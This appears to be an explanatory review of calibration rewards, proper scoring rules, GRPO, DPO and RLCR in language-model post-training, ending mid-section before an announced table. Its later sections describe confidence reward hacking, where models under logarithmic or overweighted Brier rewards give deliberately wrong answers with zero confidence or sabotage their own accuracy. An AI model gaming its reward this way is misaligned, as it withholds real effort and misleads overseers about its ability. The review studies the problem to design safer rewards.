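# Calibration rewards and proper scoring rules in language model post-training

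## Calibration, scoring rules and the training methods involved

In forecasting, calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, if a large language model writes a probability of being right next to each answer, about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% should be correct. This written probability is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence.

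*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists two other ways to get a confidence from a model. The first is to multiply together the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its response, and the second is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Stated confidence needs neither access to the model's internals nor repeated sampling, and anyone can read it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mentions two practical uses, selective prediction, where a system returns only the answers that meet some confidence level, and routing, where confidence helps decide which model should handle a question.

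A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then make it useful through further training, called post-training. For models that reason through mathematics or code, the standard method is to let the model attempt many questions and reward it for correct answers. This reward does not depend on the model's confidence, so researchers have tried changing the reward, or the training examples, to encourage accurate confidence. Many of their methods come from the theory of proper scoring rules, which began with weather forecasts around 1950.

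### Three measures on ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five answers, four of which are right, and 60% confidence in the other five, two of which are right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

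The model is overconfident in both groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Real evaluations usually divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses ten. The choice of bins matters a little because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel each other out.

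The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It does not use bins. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the ten answers sum to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

Discrimination is whether a reader could use the confidence to tell good answers from bad, and neither number measures it directly. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has six correct and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and the lower in 2, and the other 10 are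 ties, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

If the model states 80% and 40% instead of 90% and 60%, ECE drops to zero and the Brier score drops to 0.200. AUROC does not change because the order of the answers is the same. The improvement of 0.025 in the Brier score is the average squared gap that the correction removed, and the remaining 0.200 reflects how imperfectly the two groups separate right answers from wrong ones. A model can therefore have good discrimination and poor calibration, or the reverse. For example, a model that stated 99% for every correct answer and 98% for every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC but be badly overconfident. If the model here stated 60% for all ten answers, it would have an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

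### Proper scoring rules

Using a score to grade forecasts is one thing. Paying someone by it is harder, because people adapt to whatever earns the payment. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about just this at the U.S. Weather Bureau: forecasters could do better on a verification scheme by "playing the system" than by writing down what they expected. He proposed the squared-error score as a scheme that gave them no reason to. His worked example has ten forecasts of rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions, and a score of 0.19. A forecaster with no ability to tell one day from another could do no better than to state 30% every time, for a score of 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and his figures are double those of the modern version.)

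Let z be the outcome, 1 or 0; let p be the true probability that z is 1, as far as the forecaster can know it; and let q be the probability the forecaster states. A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of q and z. It is proper if stating q = p gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other q does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this definition, in 1956. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats scores as rewards to maximize, while most newer work treats them as penalties to minimize. Reinforcement learning maximizes reward, so it uses the Brier score with a minus sign.

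That the negative Brier score is strictly proper takes two lines. With probability p the forecaster receives −(1 − q)², and otherwise −q², so the expected reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not involve q, and −(q − p)² reaches its maximum of zero only at q = p.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: log q if z is 1, log(1 − q) if z is 0. Its expected value is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), and the derivative with respect to q is

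p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

This is positive below p and negative above it, so the only maximum is again at q = p.

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize misstated probabilities quite differently. If an answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct, stating 0.7 earns an average of −0.21 under the negative Brier score, stating 0.9 earns −0.25, and stating 1 earns −0.30. Under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), the same statements earn −0.61, −0.76 and minus infinity. The logarithmic loss is unlimited when something given zero probability happens, whereas the negative Brier score never falls below −1.

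Some plausible scoring rules are not proper. Suppose a model states confidence q in its answer and receives a reward of q if the answer is correct and 1 − q if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is linear in q with slope 2p − 1, so the model does best by stating 100% whenever p exceeds one half. Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about this linear score for forecasts of continuous quantities, where it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the likeliest values.

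A proper score can be pictured as a series of bets that an answer is right, one for each threshold c between 0 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery trace this idea to the statistician Schervish. Bet c makes money on average only if the chance of being right exceeds c, and a model that states a probability q of being right takes every bet with a threshold below q. The model therefore takes some losing bets if it overstates its confidence and misses some winning ones if it understates it. Scoring rules differ in the size of the bets. The Brier score makes them all equal, while the logarithmic score makes them grow without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. A reward that penalizes errors and lets the model decline to answer is equivalent to just one of these bets.

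Waghmare and Ziegel point out that multiplying a scoring rule by a positive constant, or adding any amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change which forecast is best. A bonus for correct answers is such an amount, so it does not change the best confidence for a given answer. They also note that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule matters for training.

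A scoring rule can be proper without rewarding correct answers. The expected negative Brier score of an honest forecaster is −p(1 − p), which is the same at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.95. This is harmless in meteorology, because forecasters don't affect the weather. But a language model's choice of answer determines the probability p that it is correct, so methods such as RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards) subtract the Brier score from a reward for correctness instead of using the Brier score alone.

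### Rewarding correct answers only

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a procedure scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the procedure automatically checks responses against a known answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

The expected reward of an answer is then p, its probability of being right. It does not depend on the stated confidence q, so a model earns the same whether it writes 5%, 50% or 100%. Abstaining earns 0, the same as an error, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance, for example, earns 0.05 on average. Damani and colleagues start from the observation that this reward does not distinguish a confident correct answer from a lucky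 one, or an abstention from a mistake.

The algorithm behind most of the experiments on calibration rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Any such algorithm needs a baseline, because a reward of 1 means little until one knows what the model usually gets on that question. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict it, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO takes the baseline from the model's own attempts. It samples a group of responses to the same question, scores each one, and computes for each an advantage:

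advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. The original version also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, but Damani and colleagues leave this penalty out, as do Ma and colleagues. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, while Ma and colleagues sampled 8.

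In a group of eight responses with two correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If one correct response ends with "confidence: 95%" and the other with "confidence: 20%", every token in both, including the confidence tokens, still gets +1.73. For any given answer, the direct effect of training on the stated confidence averages out to zero. The confidence can still shift because of sampling noise and the side effects of training everything else, since the same network weights produce the answer and the confidence.

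Abstention fares worse. If seven responses abstain and the eighth guesses correctly, the guess gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each abstention gets about −0.38. If each guess has a 5% chance of being correct, about a third of groups of eight guesses contain at least one correct answer. When every response in a group is wrong or abstains, all the rewards are equal, so all the advantages are zero and the errors are not penalized.

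Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with GRPO on mathematics problems and measured how its confidence changed. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so almost every response had confidence near 1. A version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

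The two values of that overconfidence measure match the paper's averages over five mathematics benchmarks for confidence computed from token probabilities, so the rise probably concerns that kind of confidence and not the confidence the model states in its output. Ordinary ECE for token-based confidence fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. For stated confidence, the overconfidence measure and ECE both fell (ECE from 0.435 to 0.372), but discrimination worsened, with AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance. After training, the model's stated confidence was still far too high, though less so than before, and was less useful for spotting errors.

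### Learning from preferences

Many qualities of a response have no answer key, so developers rely on comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model first learns from examples of good responses. It then generates two responses to each prompt, and people mark which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give higher scores to the responses people are likely to prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

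The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that people choose A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. Training minimizes −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over the pairs in which people chose A. This loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so minimizing it trains the reward model to forecast human choices accurately. The loss does not take into account whether the chosen response was true.

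In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model is trained to maximize its expected reward minus β times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets to the same goal without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the maximization problem. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and π₀(y) for the reference model's. The best π is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β), which raises the probability of well-rewarded responses and lowers that of the others. Solving for the reward gives

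r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The extra term is very expensive to compute, as it involves a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting what is left into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss for a preferred response A and a rejected response B:

−log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ).

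The implicit reward is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is high when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model. At the start the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to about 0.626. A pair gets more weight in the update the more wrongly the implicit reward orders its two responses, so pairs already ranked correctly by a wide margin have little further effect.

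The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. The loss also has no term for correctness or confidence. DPO will fit a pair whether the hedged or the assured answer is marked as preferred, so any gain in calibration must come from how developers choose the pairs.

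## Adding a Brier term to the correctness reward

One way to give a model a reason to state its confidence accurately is to keep the reward for correct answers and subtract the Brier score. Damani and colleagues did this with RLCR, which they introduced in July 2025. The model writes its reasoning, then its answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1, each between its own pair of tags. A program compares the answer with the known one, reads off the confidence q, and computes

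reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A separate reward encourages the model to use all the tags in the right order.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

A correctness-only reward would be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence q. With RLCR, multiplying out the square gives a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. An answer stated with certainty therefore gets 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. At any given confidence, a right answer gets 2q more than a wrong one, so at zero confidence correctness makes no difference to the reward.

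If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the model does best by stating the answer's true probability of being right as its confidence (q = p), and it then earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right can earn at most 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance at most 0.16. Damani and colleagues prove both results as the two parts of a theorem.

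The best expected reward is p², so the gain from an improvement depends on where p starts. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. Under a correctness-only reward, both would add 0.1. RLCR therefore gives a model less incentive to improve on questions it almost always gets wrong.

The second part of the theorem also requires a large enough bonus for correct answers. If the bonus were 0.5 instead of 1, an answer with a 20% chance of being right, given with 20% confidence, would earn 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.06 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In general, the bonus must be at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, at every confidence q. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which is at most 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough.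 For the logarithmic score the difference has no upper limit, so no finite bonus is enough.

Training uses GRPO with 32 responses per question, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the earlier example of a group of eight responses, two are correct, one at 95% confidence and one at 20%. If three of the wrong responses state 90% confidence and the other three state 30%, the average reward is −0.17.

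| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 95% | 1.00 | +1.17 |
| Right, 20% | 0.36 | +0.53 |
| Wrong, 90% | −0.81 | −0.64 |
| Wrong, 30% | −0.09 | +0.08 |

The confidence now affects the advantage. The cautious wrong answers even get a small positive advantage, because their rewards are above the group's average. If all eight responses were wrong, the model would still learn to lower its confidence.

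### Results on familiar kinds of questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, on two kinds of questions. The first came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. Each training question came with eight paragraphs, and in two thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had to guess. The 1,000 test questions kept both of the needed paragraphs. The second kind was 15,000 math problems with numerical answers. The math results are averages over three benchmarks.

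| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Math accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness-only plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |

A model that is right 63% of the time would have an ECE of 0.37 if it always gave a confidence of 1. The correctness-only model came close to this, with almost all its confidences between 0.9 and 1. Training with RLCR spread the confidences over the whole range and reduced ECE to 0.03, but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

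With RLCR, the Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that stated 62% confidence for every answer would score about 0.235, so most of the improvement came from removing general overconfidence. A smaller part came from separating correct answers from incorrect ones, which RLCR did only moderately well (AUROC 0.69). The correctness-only model's answer-token probabilities separated them slightly better (AUROC 0.72) but were poorly calibrated (ECE 0.36).

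The comparison could be unfair because the correctness-only model was never trained to state a confidence or analyze its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues tested this by giving it RLCR's prompt, including the instruction to write an analysis, but its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they prompted the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113. The reward therefore accounts for most of the gain, though the analysis adds a smaller, useful improvement while making responses about twice as long.

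The size of the calibration gain depends on the model. With OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from another family, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, against 0.38 for the correctness-only reward. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36. For both models, the two methods' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

The strongest baseline was a separate confidence classifier. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of the 7-billion-parameter base model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. The classifier was slightly worse than RLCR on HotpotQA, but on math it had the same ECE and a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). It is the better choice for finding errors in mathematics if there is enough compute to run two large models.

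The researchers closed this gap with a short warm-up before RLCR. They had DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, write uncertainty analyses for 500 of the base model's solutions, then trained the base model to imitate them. After RLCR, the model's AUROC on math rose to 0.78 and its ECE fell to 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects also fell. Without the warm-up, RLCR had produced rather generic analyses on math that had little connection to particular steps of the solution.

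### Confidence as a voting weight

A common way to raise accuracy is to sample several responses to a question and take the most frequent answer. Stated confidence can serve as a weight in this vote. Suppose three responses give answer A with confidences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and two give answer B with 0.7 and 0.6. An ordinary vote picks A by three to two, while a weighted vote picks B by 1.3 to 0.8.

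Damani and colleagues tested confidence-weighted voting with the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model on seven datasets. On average, it was more accurate than ordinary voting, taking the most confident response, or weighting votes by the probability the model assigned to each response. The method needs no second model to score the responses.

Sampling several analyses of the same answer and averaging their confidences improved the Brier score, but only modestly, because the confidences were usually close together. If only one answer to a question can be right, the model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA, the sums for RLCR clustered around 1.

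### How the optimizer can distort a proper reward

The theorem establishes which response has the highest expected reward, but whether training produces that response depends on the optimizer. Standard GRPO can train the model toward a different response because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, demonstrated this problem on tasks where a model forecasts the probability of an event whose outcome is partly random.

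Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, the reward is the negative Brier score, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. If the event happens, the forecast of 0.9 scores 0.08 higher. If it doesn't, that forecast scores 0.32 lower. The honest forecast of 0.7 therefore scores 0.04 higher on average. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation always turns the advantages into +1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that this keeps only the sign of the difference. The forecast of 0.9 gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4, and training moves the model toward it.

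Larger groups soften the effect without removing it. Write σ₁ for the typical standard deviation of a group's rewards when the event happens and σ₀ for the same when it does not. Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage of a forecast q is approximately

p (r(q, 1) − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r(q, 0) − μ₀)/σ₀,

where r is the reward and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average rewards in the two cases. Without the two divisions this would be the true advantage. With them, the optimizer acts as if the odds of the event were σ₀/σ₁ times their true value.

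For forecasts close to a value q, this factor is about q/(1 − q) under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. At q = 0.7 it is 2.3, so the target for an event with a true chance of 70% is about 84%. As the forecasts rise to 84%, the factor grows to more than 5 and the target moves to about 93%. The target is always above the current forecasts if the event is more likely than not, so they keep rising toward certainty, and they fall toward zero if it is less likely than not.

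Experiments produced the same drift to extreme forecasts. In a simulation with 20 categories of questions, each with its own hidden probability, standard GRPO gave the lowest available forecast for every category below 50% and the highest for every category above it. Its ECE was 0.239, against 0.002 without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to forecast the results of real biology experiments, specifically whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in human cells. ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO, which does not use this division, reached 0.038. Accuracy was 67% or 68% for all of them, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem.

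Both experiments used a logarithmic reward. Bereket and Leskovec did not train a model with the Brier score, but they calculated the advantages it would produce and found the same pattern of bias. On the biology task, they compared all methods at the same late point in training, although standard GRPO's validation reward had started to fall early on. Stopping sooner would probably have made standard GRPO's forecasts look less extreme.

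In RLCR, unlike in these tasks, responses to one question can give different answers, some right and some wrong. But when they all give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, and the division distorts their confidences just as it distorts forecasts. Damani and colleagues removed it, following earlier work on forecasting.

### Forecasting real events

In forecasting, the model outputs only a probability and doesn't influence the outcome, so the Brier score works as a reward without a bonus for correctness.

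Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They trained on the questions in chronological order and only once, because a second pass would have let the model memorize the outcomes. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates after the last training question resolved.

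With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, which is direct evidence that the distortion occurs with a Brier reward. But removing the division also led some responses to mix Chinese into English text or break off into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and for missing explanations, then trained on another 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news.

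| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts a baseline and does not divide. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The trained models matched or beat o1, a much larger model that was then a leading reasoning model, but remained well behind the market. Their forecasts still contained some information that the market lacked. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the ReMax forecasts earned a profit of $52 on an outlay of $433, nearly all of it from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%.

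A single outcome gives a noisy reward for a forecast. If a team has a 70% chance of winning, a forecast of 70% scores −0.09 when the team wins and −0.49 when it loses, though the forecast was equally good both times. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, met this problem when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate win probabilities during American football games. Scoring forecasts against the actual result failed, and the updates also corrupted the model's written reasoning. They instead scored forecasts against the share of past games that teams had won from a similar situation. To stop the updates from corrupting the reasoning, they either had the model forecast directly or excluded the reasoning tokens from the update.

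Scoring a forecast against the long-run win rate instead of a single result removes the noise of individual outcomes without changing which forecast scores best. With this reward and direct forecasting, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market. But a simple table of past win rates reached the same Brier score, so the language model added no accuracy. The method also needs many comparable past cases, which most political questions lack, unlike football.

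Later work covers a wider range of questions and rewards. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained an 8-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions generated from daily news, and its accuracy and calibration both improved. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper rules as rewards. Some are most sensitive to forecasts of unlikely events, and one is sensitive mainly to forecasts near 50%. *AlphaBet* (2026) separates forecasting agents' error from gathering poor evidence from their error in reporting a probability, and explains how GRPO's division can distort the reported probability.

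### Variants of the reward

Before RLCR, SaySelf (Xu et al., 2024) also used reinforcement learning with the Brier score to train stated confidence, along with written reflections on the model's uncertainty. According to Damani and colleagues, SaySelf optimized only calibration and was not tested on reasoning tasks.

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) ask the model how confident it is that its answer is right (a) and that its reasoning is sound (r). They start from RLCR's reward and subtract a further penalty, λ₁(a − r)² if the answer is right and λ₂r² if it is wrong. They want the model to be sure of an answer only if it is also sure of the steps that led to it.

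With the extra penalty, the reward is no longer proper. Errors push r down, and the first penalty then pulls a down toward r. If both weights equal λ, the best answer confidence is p/(1 + λp(1 − p)), which is below p whenever the outcome is uncertain. For p = 0.7, it is 0.69 with λ = 0.1 and 0.58 with λ = 1. This bias can still help in practice because most models start out overconfident.

On six math benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.18, against 0.22 for Lee and Lee's own run of RLCR, and kept more of the accuracy of correctness-only training. With Qwen3-8B, their ECEs were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.16), but RL-ARC had a higher AUROC (0.83 against 0.76). RLCR's ECE of 0.22 with Qwen2.5-7B is about twice what Damani and colleagues reported for math with the same base model, but the test sets differ, and Lee and Lee's includes difficult competition problems.

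*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to questions that call for several answers, such as a list of possible diagnoses. The model writes several distinct answers in one response, each with its own confidence, and the reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. With three answers, the squared error of each confidence therefore counts a third as much relative to correctness as it does in RLCR.

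On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be right, sets of three contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. The sets used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. The first diagnosis was right less often (43% compared with 55%), but its confidence was just as well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.02.

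On HotpotQA questions with one or both key paragraphs missing, the ECE of the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right, even though fewer than 30% of the sets contained the correct answer. The reward penalizes this, but Puri and colleagues found that the model did not explore enough during training to stop doing it.

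## Logarithmic scores and deliberate wrong answers

Training shapes a language model's answers as well as its stated confidence, so a proper scoring rule alone does not make it answer well. A model can always give an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as nonsense or a blank, and state zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. If this earns a higher reward than a real attempt at a hard question, training pushes the model toward it. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking. Replying "unknown" also counts if the grader marks it wrong.

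Suppose the reward adds the logarithmic score to the usual 1 for a right answer. A right answer with confidence q then earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the chance of being right is p and the model honestly states it, the average reward is

p(1 + ln p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) = p − H(p).

Here H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Entropy is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at about 0.69, when p is one half. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence always receives a reward of ln 1 = 0. An honest attempt therefore has a higher expected reward only if p > H(p), which requires p to be above about 0.648.

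The Brier score can cause the same problem if it has too much weight. With a doubled Brier term, a right answer earns 1 − 2(1 − q)² and a wrong one −2q². The best average reward is 2p² − p, which is negative below p = 0.5.

| Chance of being right | RLCR (p²) | Doubled Brier term | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
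| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The logarithmic column is lowest near p = 0.27. Below that point, a slight drop in accuracy raises the reward. Between 0.27 and 0.648, a small improvement in accuracy also raises the reward, but abandoning accuracy altogether raises it more. Training in this range may never reach the higher-reward strategy unless the model happens to try an answer that is almost certain to be wrong and gives it almost no confidence.

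Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which this strategy is easy to find. Each question has five options with hidden probabilities. The model sees between zero and five random draws, predicts the next one and states its confidence. The prompt also says that if the model is very unsure, it can answer −1, which is never right, with zero confidence. After training on 10,000 such questions with the logarithmic score, Qwen2.5-7B answered −1 almost every time. Its accuracy was 0, but its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00. With RLCR's usual Brier term, the model kept making real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, but it scored worse on both calibration measures, with an ECE of 0.02 and a Brier score of 0.22.

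### Which rewards are safe

Tan and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. For RLCR, f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q². They require three properties:

- Interpretability: as confidence rises, f rises and g falls.
- Proper scoring: the expected reward p f(q) + (1 − p) g(q) is highest at q = p.
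- Best effort: the expected reward of an honest model, p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), rises with p.

Each property also has a weak version that allows ties. A correctness-only reward satisfies only the weak versions of the first two, because the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. It satisfies the strict version of best effort, because the expected reward is p. Interpretability follows from proper scoring, so only best effort adds to the classical theory.

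Best effort has to be required because a model can deliberately lower its own chance of being right. For example, it can turn a 60% chance into a 30% chance by answering properly half the time and writing nonsense the other half. If a model that reports its confidence honestly gets a higher expected reward at 30% than at 60%, it can increase its reward by sabotaging its answers this way.

A short derivation turns the three properties into a test. Assume that f and g are smooth. For q = p to be the best confidence, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to q must be zero there, so p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. This links the slopes of the two curves through a single function w:

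f′(q) = (1 − q) w(q) and g′(q) = −q w(q).

In the betting picture of scoring rules, w(q) is the size of the bet at threshold q. It is 2 at every threshold for the Brier score and 1/(q(1 − q)) for the logarithmic score. It must never be negative, because a negative bet would reward the model for misstating its confidence.

If a model reports its true probability p of being right, its expected reward is p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p), where f and g are the rewards for right and wrong answers. The derivative is f(p) − g(p), because the other two terms, p f′(p) and (1 − p) g′(p), cancel under a proper scoring rule. Greater accuracy therefore raises the expected reward as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. This difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so it only needs to be checked at the lowest confidence.

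Tan and colleagues prove that a reward has the weak versions of all three properties exactly when such a w exists and is never negative, and f(0) ≥ g(0). (If f or g is infinite at zero, the inequality applies to their limits.) If w is always positive, the strict versions hold too.

RLCR only just passes, since f(0) and g(0) are both 0. The reward with the doubled Brier term fails because f(0) is −1 and g(0) is 0. The logarithmic reward fails by an infinite amount. Damani and colleagues' theorem covers rewards with a fixed bonus for correctness, while this one also covers bonuses that vary with confidence.

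### Hacking on real questions

Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit unsafe rewards in practice by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on four datasets, including BigMath (a collection of math problems), DeepMath-103K (a harder collection), and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. They used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The table shows accuracy by difficulty.

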